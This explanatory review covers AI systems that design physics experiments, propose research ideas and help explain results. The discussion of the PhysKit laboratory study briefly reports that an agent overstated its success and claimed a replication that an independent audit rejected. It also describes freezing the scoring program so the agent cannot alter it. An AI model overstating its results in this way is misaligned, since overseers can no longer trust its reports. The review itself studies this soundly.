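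Arlt and colleagues point out that three examples never determine how a sequence continues. In six of the 20 families, the best program continued the sequence in an unintended way. For the "Dyck 1" family, its larger setups produced valid states that lacked some of the intended terms, and the setups included crystals that contributed nothing. The team suggests that some of these unintended continuations might themselves be interesting families.

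For the eight families in which no program matched all three examples, the team suggests that the rule may be too complex for the model, or that no such setup may exist with the allowed number of photons. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Training on more than three sizes would reduce the ambiguity, as Arlt and colleagues note. But in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that more examples can make programs less general. They studied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring ones. The system produced more general programs when they showed it its earlier solutions only for small sizes, while still scoring the programs on a range of sizes. Arlt and colleagues, by contrast, tested larger sizes only after training, to choose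 among finished programs, so the model never learned from those tests.

A program's length can sometimes show that it doesn't capture the general rule. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) examined 42 runs whose programs failed on new cases, although 36 of those programs had been perfect on the final set of examples. The failed programs often contained many special cases and averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones. Length wouldn't have exposed the faulty GHZ program, which has as many lines as the correct one.

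### Quantum circuits and other fields

The team also applied the method to quantum circuits, sequences of operations on qubits, the two-level units of a quantum computer. A smaller model, with 44 million parameters, wrote a program that makes GHZ states of any size. The program puts the first qubit into an equal superposition of its two levels. A chain of controlled-NOT gates then passes the level from each qubit to the next, which leaves the qubits in a superposition of all being in level 0 and all being in level 1.

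The program ends by applying a Z gate, which reverses the sign of level 1, to the first and last qubits. In the term where every qubit is in level 1, the two sign changes cancel, so these lines have no effect. Without them, the program is the standard textbook circuit. The example shows that the method works outside optics, though people had already solved this problem.

Arlt and colleagues expect that the method could also design microscopes, gravitational-wave detectors, particle-physics hardware and molecules, and the University of Tübingen adds materials science and engineering. Computing time might not be the main obstacle. The gravitational-wave simulator Finesse took 1.2 seconds per simulation in the earlier example. At that speed, simulating 56 million programs at three sizes would take about 56,000 processor-hours, close to what the team used for optics.

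The training data would be a bigger problem. In quantum optics, every valid random program is a perfect solution for the states it produces, and a user then asks for another state that some program may produce exactly. A random detector is also a perfect solution for its own noise level, but users want less noise than any known detector has, and random programs would include few such detectors, if any.

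### How much the code explains

Arlt and colleagues say the readable code makes it easy to uncover the principles behind the solutions. Their diagrams of the two new families mark groups of sources that repeat as the number of photons grows. These groups correspond to lines inside the program's loop. Krenn describes the programs as reusable rules that researchers can examine and apply to new problems.

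The loop makes the repetition visible, which a list of sources for a single size doesn't. But the GHZ program contains nothing about rings or matchings. The explanation of why it works comes from the graph description of experiments, which people had developed earlier. The code also doesn't indicate which lines matter, as the two Z gates show. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), a study that used AlphaEvolve to write programs imitating how people and language models play a game, is more cautious about such code. It treats its programs as hypotheses about the players' behaviour, and analyses the simplest programs that fit well instead of the ones that fit best.

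Arlt and colleagues didn't measure whether physicists understood the programs faster than individual designs. The programs are short partly because the training data contained at most 12 lines before the loop and 12 inside it. Much longer programs are poor explanations. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's programs could be over 1,000 lines long, and the mathematicians mostly judged them by the objects the programs produced and by pictures of those objects.

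The model doesn't check its own output either. In the optics study, separate software simulates every setup, so a wrong program wastes little more than computing time. The simulations stop at 12 photons, however, so they can't confirm that the six solutions work for all sizes. There is good evidence that they do. Every program that was correct for ten photons was also correct for 12. On random test families, the success rate fell as the team required more sizes to match, but then seemed to level off, which suggests that programs that pass a few extra sizes are usually right. A proof would settle the matter, and the ring provides one for the GHZ program.

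Other software can sometimes supply the proof. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write programs that construct small Kakeya sets in finite number systems. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. For one three-dimensional construction, another system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size and a proof, which AlphaProof then turned into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection to elliptic curves, a type of equation studied in number theory, which explained why part of the formula was irregular. That proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

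People also chose the 20 families in the optics study. They started with the PyTheus team's collection, kept only families with a clear rule in terms of N, and limited the number of photons. Arlt told Gragera Garcés that physicists now think less about how to put components together and more about which configurations a computer should explore. He doesn't claim that the model replaces the work of choosing families. The model could in principle suggest some, since its unintended continuations are also families. But the team hasn't yet examined them enough to know whether any are physically interesting, and the fidelity score can't show this because it only compares a state with a target that someone has already chosen.

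## AI agents that propose the research question as well

*Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) presents AI-Mandel, a group of language-model agents that read papers and propose ideas in quantum optics without being given a particular problem to solve. The agents pass their ideas to PyTheus, which searches for an experimental setup. The system is named after Leonard Mandel, one of the physicists behind the 1991 experiment on path identity.

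Whether people still set the goals depends on what "goal" means. A goal can be a target within a field, such as a particular quantum gate, and AI-Mandel picks these itself. It can also be the choice of field, for example quantum optics over neutrino physics, or a judgment about what is worth knowing. AI-Mandel's designers picked the field and told the agents what counts as interesting.

### Ratings of machine-written ideas

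Earlier systems proposed ideas but didn't carry them out. One of these, SciMuse, uses the language model GPT-4 to suggest projects for pairs of researchers. It can draw on a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appear in the same paper. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, invited 267 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate SciMuse's ideas. The 110 who took part, nearly all of them natural scientists, gave 4,451 ratings from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

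Some of the ideas came from pairs of concepts that a neural network predicted would attract many citations together. These ideas scored 2.35 on average, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs and 2.41 for ideas that GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' paper titles alone, so predicted citations did not help in finding interesting ideas.

Those ratings date from 2024. An updated version of the study compares ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.2, with ideas from people. Seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. Six group leaders in physics-related fields rated these and 160 ideas from GPT-5.2 without knowing which were which. The students' ideas averaged 2.47 and GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58, a difference that could be due to chance. The same six people had given GPT-4's ideas an average of 2.50. SciMuse's low scores may therefore reflect how group leaders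 rate quick suggestions in general. The comparison doesn't show that a model can match a physicist who has thought about a problem for months.

An interesting idea may be impractical. Gu and Krenn cite research on language processing in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but a separate study found the AI ideas harder to carry out.

### How AI-Mandel chooses and tests an idea

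AI-Mandel tries to turn each idea into a design. Its agents are separate copies of OpenAI's model o4-mini, each with its own instructions:

1. The Researcher receives three random abstracts from quantum physics, a description of PyTheus with examples, and two concepts that it must combine. It can search for more papers before it drafts three ideas and picks one.
2. The Novelty Supervisor compares the idea with known PyTheus designs and the agents' earlier ideas. Its instructions set the standard of a selective physics journal.
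3. The Judge checks whether the physics makes sense and whether PyTheus could handle the problem.
4. The Expert translates an accepted idea into an instruction file and runs PyTheus. If the run fails, the Expert uses the error message to correct the file.

When either reviewing agent rejects an idea, it gives reasons, and the Researcher revises the proposal. Every third round, a Mediator points out where the conversation has stalled.

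| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| Both reviewing agents accepted the idea | 187 |
| PyTheus completed a design at least once | 184 |
| People selected the idea as most interesting | 7 |
| People developed the idea into a paper of its own | 2 |

The Expert made 804 attempts, of which 739 succeeded. People made by far the largest cut, from 184 ideas to seven. Arlt and colleagues believe that many of the other ideas could become papers or student theses, but they were judging their own system, and no outside physicists rated the ideas blind.

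People had also narrowed the choice in advance. The prompts allow only linear optics, sources of single photons or photon pairs, and detectors. They steer the Researcher towards networks, protocols and transformations, and rule out ideas whose only aim is to produce a quantum state. The two concepts come from a program that forecasts high-impact combinations, an approach that failed to raise interest in the SciMuse study. The concepts did make the ideas in AI-Mandel more varied.

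### One idea in full: exchanging the states of two distant photons

One of the two ideas that became papers was a SWAP gate for photons in different places. A SWAP gate exchanges the states of two photons, so |a, b⟩ becomes |b, a⟩. The easy way to do this is to send each photon to the other's location, but teleporting both states is more elegant. In standard teleportation, two stations share an entangled pair, and the sender makes a Bell-state measurement on the incoming photon and one half of the pair. After a correction that depends on the result, the other half is in the incoming photon's original state.

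The Expert's instruction file lists the four required results: 00 → 00, 01 → 10, 10 → 01 and 11 → 11. It allows four extra photons. It also forbids a direct link between each input and the output where that input's state should appear. Without this restriction, PyTheus could have solved the problem by sending each input photon directly to that output.

PyTheus found a solution, and people worked out how it functions. Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025) explain in *Automated Discovery of Non-local Photonic Gates* that it contains a new process related to quantum teleportation.

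1. A polarising beam splitter sends the horizontal part along one path and the vertical part along another. Each path ends at a detector.
2. On each path is a crystal that can emit a pair. One photon of the pair continues along the path to the detector, and the other goes to the output.
3. Experimenters keep only the runs in which both detectors fire. The incoming photon can set off just one of them, so the crystal on the other path must have supplied the second photon.
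4. If the incoming photon was horizontal, the crystal on the vertical path must have fired, and its partner photon leaves horizontally polarised. If the incoming photon was vertical, the other crystal fired and the output is vertical.

Nothing reveals which crystal fired, so both possibilities remain in superposition. If each crystal emits a pair with amplitude g, the output is

g(α|H⟩ + β|V⟩)

With g = 0.1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the two amplitudes are 0.08 and 0.06. The probability of success is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01, and rescaling the amplitudes gives 0.8 and 0.6 again. The probability is g² for every incoming state, so selecting successful runs doesn't distort the state. The original photon ends at a detector, and a photon that a crystal produced now has the original photon's state.

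In this version, the crystals have to be on the incoming photon's path, so the input and output can't be far apart. Arlt and colleagues solve this by erasing the information about the photons' paths later, which loses some photons but allows a large distance between input and output. Two such processes, one in each direction, make a SWAP gate, which nobody has reported building.

The agents' own summary of the idea was more conventional, with entangled helper pairs and a central measurement on four photons. PyTheus found a setup that needed neither a shared entangled pair nor a Bell-state measurement. People then noticed its resemblance to teleportation and extended the pattern to more levels. Arlt and colleagues acknowledge that AI-Mandel couldn't recognise this connection. The agents posed a useful question, but the most interesting result came from people studying the setup that PyTheus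 found.

Krenn's group has also given differing accounts of who posed the question. The paper on AI-Mandel credits the agents with the idea for the SWAP gate. The paper on gates, from the same month, credits PyTheus with the solutions but calls it an open question whether automated systems could generate research questions.

The other paper, *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (Arlt, Krenn and Gu, 2025), is clearer and states that AI-Mandel conceived the initial research directions. The agents proposed entangling two qubits at separate sites, with each qubit spread over four photons so that errors can be detected. People then interpreted and checked the designs, and added related ones for GHZ states, W states and three-level codes. The agents' idea combines path identity with error correction, both well known to the group,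 and is a sensible next step that a good student might have proposed.

### Completed searches that miss the idea

A successful PyTheus run shows that the program found a setup for the instruction file. The file can still misstate the idea, and this happens even among the seven ideas that people selected.

One of these is a SUM gate for two photons with three levels each. The gate leaves the first photon's level unchanged and adds it to the second's, starting again at 0 after 2. The instruction file printed in the paper is wrong for three of the nine cases.

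| Input levels | Correct output | Output in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

The file also turns 0, 0 into 0, 0, so three different inputs give the same output, which can't happen in a reversible gate. The Judge wouldn't have caught the mistake because it reviews the description of the idea before the Expert writes the file.

Another selected idea was to perform entanglement swapping and teleportation in a superposition of both orders. The target in its file, |100001⟩ + |000101⟩, does not represent the order of the two operations. Four of the six photons have the same level in both terms, which leaves an ordinary entangled pair in the first and fourth paths. The file forbids a source that joins these two paths directly, but PyTheus had already solved that kind of problem in 2023.

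People may have contributed more to a third idea than the paper suggests. The paper describes teleporting a quantum state around a closed ring of stations to create a phase that depends on the loop. The agents' summary instead describes an open chain whose two ends become entangled when a setting crosses a threshold, and the file specifies only an entangled pair.

The SWAP file is correct, so these errors don't affect that result, but they mean that fewer than 184 ideas became faithful designs. An extra agent that compared each file with its idea might catch many mismatches, and a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the error in the SUM gate.

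### Anubuddhi: a design from one line of text

*Anubuddhi* (Rithvik, 2025) instead leaves the goal to the user, who types a request such as "Design a Hong-Ou-Mandel interferometer". Language-model agents then choose from more than 50 basic components, draw a layout and write code to simulate it. The user can ask for changes, and any design the user approves joins a library for later requests. The agents therefore do much of the work of choosing parts and settings, and the user doesn't need to write a target state or an objective function.

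Rithvik tested the system on 13 standard experiments, including teleportation, quantum cryptography and GHZ states. Physicists already know how to do all of these, so the test measured how well the system handles familiar tasks. A language model compared each simulation with its design and gave the designs scores of 8 or 9 out of 10. A high score means that the simulation represents the intended physics, but Rithvik warns that experts still need to check the numbers.

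The Hong–Ou–Mandel design scored 9 out of 10, but the gap between its expected and simulated results is only partly explained. Identical photons leave the beam splitter together, so joint detections should almost disappear. In the simulation they fell from 20,761 to 2,983, giving a reported visibility of 0.75 instead of the expected 0.93. Rithvik attributes the gap mainly to random variation in the counts, but a count of 2,983 typically varies by only about 55, its square root. Part of the gap comes from the formula, since dividing the drop by the maximum, as is usual for this effect, gives 0.86.

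### Six goals from a physics laboratory

A team at the University of Maryland also chose the goals itself, but gave its agents harder problems. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten requirements. Three are scientific norms that require agents to report results honestly, verify them independently and record every step. Five concern how people work with agents. People should give explicit instructions, keep the agent's working text short, require approval for risky actions, improve the system with experience and manage resources carefully. The last two are to check that results are physically plausible and to follow proper procedures on real hardware.

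The team built these requirements into a set of instructions and scripts called PhysKit. In its main mode, physicists and an agent first agree on a goal and a way to score results. They then freeze the scoring program so that the agent can't change it. After that, the agent proposes, tests and revises solutions for hours or days.

| Goal that the physicists set | What the agents delivered |
|---|---|
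| Improve a neural network that reconstructs electric currents from magnetic images | About 33 per cent less error on simulated test data, with a quarter of the adjustable parameters |
| Find a better model of how defects in boron nitride emit light | A misfit of 0.83, compared with 2.13 for the group's published model |
| Design a microwave device that the laboratory can make and power | A design ready for fabrication, tested only in simulation |
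| Find pulse sequences that protect quantum spins from disturbance | A robust sequence with about 30 times less error than a published one, in simulation |
| Set up and tune a magnetic resonance spectrometer within 36 hours | A working instrument with a frequency precision of about 1 hertz, after 20.8 hours |
| Work out the direction of 2,178 tiny magnets from a blurred magnetic image | A method with an estimated error rate below 2 per cent, after about a dozen rounds of work over two months |

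The pulse sequences show how a fixed goal can still need revision. The search stalled after about three hours, and a human then told the agent to consult the literature, which led to the largest improvement. The top-scoring sequence had 753 times less error than the published sequence, but it soon performed worse than the published one when the physicists gave each simulated spin a slightly different local field. The agent had warned that this sequence did poorly in robustness tests. The sequence in the table had a lower score but outperformed the published one under all the conditions the physicists tested.

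In the boron nitride project, the agent passed over six models that had set a new best score. Five of them predicted withheld data less well, and one was physically inconsistent. An agent can evidently balance several criteria once people supply them. It can also overstate its success. In the spectrometer project, an independent audit rejected the agent's claim that it had replicated its best result. That result was 0.97 hertz, while the median of ten runs with the same settings was 1.47 hertz.

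Reed and colleagues conclude that agents lack scientific "taste", meaning that they are poor at judging which questions deserve attention and when to give up. The physicists set the goal in all six cases, so this conclusion rests on experience with the agents and on other studies. It is weakened slightly by the magnet problem, where the agents independently suggested the successful approach, which the team had thought of more than a year earlier but had lacked the computing power to use.

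### Which choices could pass to machines

The case for letting machines propose targets within a given field is fairly strong, because software can test many proposals with little effort. A proposal can be useful even if people could have thought of it themselves. Robert Fickler, who worked with Krenn on the experiment that MELVIN designed, says in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) that the group could also have come up with the design but didn't.

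The case for having people set the targets is that somebody would still have to find the few good ones among a machine's proposals. Reed and colleagues report that checking results has generally replaced technical work as the slowest part of a project, so hundreds of extra proposals could slow projects further. Machines can also help find the good proposals. Gu and Krenn trained a neural network on the group leaders' ratings, and its top suggestion earned a 4 or 5 about half the time, compared with about a quarter for a random one. People could therefore let machines propose and rank targets, and read only the top of the list.

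Choosing a field means committing money, equipment and years of training, and it depends on knowledge that is hard to write down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* points out that language models lack the craft that scientists develop through practice and failure. A model may be able to explain the theory of an experiment but not predict whether a particular laboratory could make it work. But no person can read the 58 million papers used to build SciMuse's network, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar subjects. The group leaders gave lower ratings when the proposed partner's work was further from their own, although Gu and Krenn can't tell whether this was because they preferred familiar topics or because the interdisciplinary ideas were weaker.

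AI-Mandel hasn't chosen its own field. Arlt and colleagues suggest giving it further tools, such as simulators for quantum circuits and thought experiments. It could then choose among several areas, but people would still decide which ones to include.

Deciding what is worth knowing is the hardest choice to hand over to a machine, because the machine needs some measure of worth. In the SciMuse data, ideas that used frequently cited concepts had higher predicted impact but tended to interest the group leaders less. A program could maximise citations or interest, but the data can't establish which of them science should value. Schaffner and Torgler, in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, add that producing results is becoming easy while accountable judgement remains scarce. This supports having a person approve a question and answer for it, even if a machine proposed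 it.

The case for letting AI agents choose the research question is that curiosity might not be unique to people. Arlt and colleagues write that we may need to understand human interest, curiosity and the desire for surprise to recreate them in artificial scientists. Krenn's long-term goal is to build such scientists, according to the University of Tübingen's *Mario Krenn on AI in Science and artificial scientists* (2025), but he also says he can't imagine science without humans. The two positions are compatible if a machine can do a scientist's work while people still decide what they want to learn from it.

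*Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, suggests a more limited role for AI. It argues that new instruments have often led to breakthroughs, and that helping to design them might be AI's most important contribution to science. People could then keep all three choices, although new instruments would change which questions they could pursue. A more sensitive gravitational-wave detector, for example, would let astronomers study what remains after two neutron stars collide.

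## What counts as understanding a design, and whether it must be a person who understands

AI-Mandel's agents proposed a gate for two distant photons, but people figured out why the setup for it works. Whether a machine could do that too depends on what it means to understand a design.

### A criterion from philosophy

In the 2022 paper *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn and colleagues look to philosophy for a definition of understanding. Carl Hempel, who did foundational work on scientific explanation, considered understanding a psychological by-product of research that philosophers could ignore. By contrast, Lord Kelvin tested understanding by asking whether one could make a mechanical model of the subject, Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to picture it, and some later philosophers looked for theories that unify separate facts.

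Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treat all of these as tools for understanding. By their own definition, people can understand a phenomenon if an intelligible theory of it exists. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can tell that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

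The same test works for a design. In the GHZ setups that a language model described in code, the photon sources form a ring, their levels alternate between 0 and 1, and every second source fires in a successful run. If one of the level-0 sources breaks, a person who has grasped the ring knows at once that the entanglement is gone, because the photons can no longer all be in level 0 and only the result with every photon in level 1 remains. Someone with only the list of sources would have to work through the possible combinations to find this out.

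Without running a simulator, a physicist can make a similar prediction about the supernova detector, in which light acts as a spring on 10-gram mirrors. The resonant frequency of a mass m on a spring is proportional to 1/√m, so mirrors four times as heavy would halve it if the spring stayed equally stiff. That could move the resonance out of the band the detector is meant to cover.

When a program returns an unexpected design, the theory is already in the simulator that scored it. This distinguishes designs from the phenomena that philosophers usually discuss, since physicists may lack a theory for a new phenomenon. With a design, they lack only a short account of the particular arrangement, so they can understand quantum optics very well and still not understand a device that obeys it.

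The words "in a given context" matter too, because whether a design is intelligible depends on the reader's training. The inventors of the graph notation could read Theseus's designs easily, but a laser specialist who had never seen the notation might find them opaque.

Krenn and colleagues apply the criterion strictly. If a computer found the best battery material ever, they would not count this as understanding unless chemists could use the underlying principles elsewhere without computation. They say the same of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which they call an oracle.

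### Three roles for a machine

Krenn and colleagues also asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas. They used the answers and the published literature to distinguish three roles for computers.

A program can act as a computational microscope, revealing what experiments can't yet reach. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein uncovered functions that differ between its open and closed forms, and changed how biologists think about the sugars attached to it.

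A program can also be a source of inspiration. One search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another, a familiar process in acid–base chemistry. Other scientists can now apply the idea to matter under pressure without running a simulation. Krenn and colleagues also class MELVIN's ten-level design and Theseus's results as sources of inspiration.

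In the last role, the program is itself an agent of understanding. Krenn and colleagues knew of no example in 2022. They explain that even if Theseus had reused its own interference trick in other designs, it would not have qualified without also explaining the trick in terms of quantum theory.

They consider a machine to have gained scientific understanding if it can either recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert.

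Their proposed test builds on the second condition. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding. Krenn and colleagues concede that some outcomes won't allow a clear judgement.

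The transfer condition alone is too generous, because a textbook can help a reader understand optics without understanding it. The referee's questions help because a book can't answer new ones. The subject matters just as much, because a language model has been trained on many explanations of established physics. The test would reveal little unless the teacher had to explain something nobody had explained before, such as an unexpected design.

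### The earlier cases compared

In every case so far, people completed the explanation.

| Program | What prompted the insight | Time to interpret | General idea | New or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELVIN | Ten entangled levels where nine seemed to be the limit | Days or weeks for some designs | Path identity with many photons and levels | Extension of experiments from the early 1990s |
| Theseus | Two ways to trigger a false signal, with opposite signs | Almost none, by the users' account | Cancelling false signals by interference | New, according to the researchers |
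| PyTheus | A setup unlike the 1993 procedure | Not reported | Entangling independent photons without a Bell-state measurement | New use of path identity |
| Urania (gravitational waves) | A 3-kilometre ring before the photodetector | Months | Removing radiation-pressure noise at the readout | Probably recovered from theory of the 1990s, with one change |
| GENETIS (neutrino antennas) | Good antennas with two unequal cones | Not reported | Favouring signals from below in a narrow borehole | Known principle, new way to apply it |
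| Language model for meta-solutions | Groups of sources that repeat in the code | Not reported | Construction rules for two families of states | New |
| AI-Mandel with PyTheus | A gate that needs no shared entangled pair | Not reported | A process related to teleportation | New, but close to a known one |

These interpretation times are rough recollections, and nobody has compared such times under controlled conditions. The large gap between Theseus and the gravitational-wave search has at least two possible causes. Quantum optics had a graph notation that removed most of the detail, and a detector with dozens of mirrors is more complicated.

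The theory behind the design had existed for decades, but Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that "it takes a lot to think this far outside of the accepted solution". As with path identity, specialists had the pieces but had not combined them into a working layout.

The table also can't show how often an unexpected design leads to an idea, because it lists only designs that people managed to explain. It omits the 56 detector designs that lack a detailed explanation. Some of them may contain a principle as useful as the ones above, and others may work through many small adjustments that no short account could capture.

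### Does an unexplained design advance physics?

In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Krenn predicts that computers will produce solutions physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

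In *Physics Is Different*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, Smidt (2026) writes that understanding in physics has always come from abstraction, which means finding the variables, models and questions that make a complex system manageable. Smidt, who develops machine learning for physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the AI-designed interferometers as a sign that AI can propose new directions, and names cost, engineering and implementation as the hurdles. But Smidt wants people to be able to follow an AI system's reasoning, so that the system can take part in the approximation, verification and debate by which physicists test ideas.

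Without an abstraction, a design is harder to adapt. If nobody knows why a detector with 187 settings works, a group that wants one for a different frequency band has to search again, and the first search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. By contrast, the physicists who understood path identity could design a new source on paper.

Other physicists care more about whether a result is reliable. In Malone's *AI’s black box problem*, a Physics World article from July 2026, the theorist David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow says reproducibility matters more than interpretability. Sutherland was talking about machine-learning models that analyse data. Without such models, physicists searching for the Higgs boson would have needed 15 to 125 per cent more data to reach the same sensitivity. Researchers have to show that a model behaves robustly across datasets and conditions, but they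 don't have to explain every detail inside it.

The argument also applies to instruments. If a detector whose working principle was unknown recorded the collision of two neutron stars, astronomers could still interpret the signal using general relativity. They would need to know how the detector responds to a gravitational wave of a given strength and frequency, which they can measure, but not why the program put a ring of mirrors where it did.

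The history of the steam engine gives some support to both positions. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) recall that the engine was a practical advance, but people could harness its full power only after research into thermodynamics. So engines ran before anyone understood their limits, and understanding later made them better. They also call for more interpretable AI tools. Such tools would help people see how a model reaches an answer, but a search program can still return a baffling design even when every step of the search is easy to follow, as it is with Urania's gradient descent.

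Trusting a validated instrument works less well when validation is expensive. Nobody can validate a 4-kilometre detector before building it, so an explanation of the design is one of the few reasons a funding agency could have to trust it. Tests also cover only the conditions people thought to test. If the resonance of the supernova detector drifted, operators who knew about the optical spring would check the laser power first. Without that knowledge, they might suspect any of a dozen components.

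Krenn's and Sutherland's views are compatible, since Krenn is discussing what physics is for and Sutherland is discussing when to believe a result. A validated but unexplained detector would advance astronomy, but it would add very little to the physics of detectors until someone could say what made it work.

### Must a person understand it?

Machines might eventually explain designs that people can't. Krenn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they expected true agents of understanding within our lifetimes. According to Newsroom America, Krenn now hopes for tools, possibly based on AI, that break an incomprehensible solution into manageable chunks. The particle theorist Admir Greljo of the University of Basel told Malone that he sees no fundamental reason why fully autonomous scientific systems couldn't emerge, though perhaps not soon. People could establish that such a system was right by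 repeating its calculations and testing its predictions, but these checks alone wouldn't make anyone understand the answer.

De Regt's criterion doesn't obviously require a human being. A machine that can foresee what a change to a design will do, and can use the same principle elsewhere, does what a physicist who understands the design can do. Krenn and colleagues allow for this, noting that the student and referee in their test could in principle also be machines. They also believe a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to people, even if it goes far beyond what experts know.

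They offer no argument for this last belief, and it may be false. Some principles might require keeping track of hundreds of interacting quantities at once, which a machine could do but a person couldn't. The machine could then design one good detector after another without people understanding the principle behind them. Krenn would not be satisfied with that, given his own account of the goal of physics, though an engineer might be.

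Leaving interpretation to machines also creates a practical problem if we still rely on human experts to judge the results. Malone points out that physicists build expertise through years of practice and failure, and that it's unclear how future experts would learn if AI did the work that used to train them. That work includes figuring out why a strange setup succeeds.

### Laws inferred from experiments

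*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) tested whether a language model can find the laws of an unknown system. Its agent, SciExplorer, used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in most tests. The agent chose the starting conditions of a simulated system, watched what happened, wrote its own analysis code and submitted an equation. Its instructions were to act as a careful computational physicist, and they contained no hints about the system.

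For mechanical systems, the score was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of the squared errors to the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. If the true accelerations are 1, 2 and 3, and the agent's equation predicts 1.1, 2 and 2.9, then R² = 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. The agent made five attempts at each system and found the correct equation at least once for all but two systems. It also did well with waves and with chains of quantum spins. In all six attempts at one two-dimensional spin model with adjustable settings, it found the right structure but was wrong by a factor of two.

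The agent had most trouble with systems unlike any known model, such as a particle moving in an arbitrary two-dimensional potential. Nägele and Marquardt think this suggests that the agent relies on its broad knowledge of physics. The agent also sometimes settled on one type of model too early and kept it despite a poor fit.

Unexpected designs are unfamiliar almost by definition, so this weakness matters here. The task is also different, because SciExplorer had to find the equations, while the equations of an AI-designed detector are already in the simulator and recovering them would explain nothing. Nor does a high score guarantee a correct account of the causes. When some particles were hidden, Nägele and Marquardt scored only the predicted motion of the visible one, so a wrong account of the hidden particles could still have received a perfect score.

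The agent's methods are more relevant than its scores. It tested for conserved quantities, looked for symmetries and changed one condition at a time. Krenn and Adhikari's team did something similar when they made all the mirrors in the simulation infinitely heavy to see whether radiation pressure mattered. When asked to pick the best of several imperfect models, the agent also tended to choose one with the right qualitative behaviour over one with a closer numerical fit, a preference roughly in line with de Regt's criterion. GPT-5 Pro is no longer among the strongest models, so the failures from 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

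### A reason for a number nobody could explain

A result from June 2026 comes closer to explaining something unexplained. Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi study jamming, in which a collection of spheres suddenly becomes rigid while remaining disordered. In 2014, they and their colleagues found that two numbers in the theory, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, add up to 1 as precisely as anyone could calculate, but they could not prove that the sum is exactly 1.

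*A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself". Parisi and Zamponi first had the model reproduce the numerical results, and asked for a proof only at the end of a 40-prompt conversation.

The proof uses a function f(t), which goes from 1 to 0, and a positive function p(t), which comes from a probability. They enter three integrals over all t:

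K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt

N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt

D = ∫ p (f′)² dt

The crucial step is to multiply the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrate. After some cancellations, this gives

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is a third number from the theory. The physicists already knew that the packing is on the edge of instability, and that this requires D = 2N. The left side is therefore zero. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, K is positive, so 1 − a − b must be zero.

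In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi said the "core intuition" was the AI's. The physicists had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a deeply hidden symmetry, and had missed a much simpler route. The first version contained minor errors, which the model corrected after the physicists pointed out inconsistencies. They also cut some passages they found obscure and unnecessary.

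This resembles the case of an unexpected design, where a calculation gives a definite result and nobody knows why. The model found a reason that experts could follow, which arguably meets the transfer condition of Krenn and colleagues. But Parisi and Zamponi had a precise statement to prove. A strange detector comes with no such statement, so somebody first has to guess that its ring might be cancelling radiation-pressure noise. Parisi and Zamponi also already knew that the identity, if true, would connect their abstract theory with a separate one based on the forces between spheres.

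AI-assisted proofs aren't always so readable. Nobody has yet understood the one that settled the Krenn–Gu conjecture, so the proof itself now needs interpreting.

### Other help with theory

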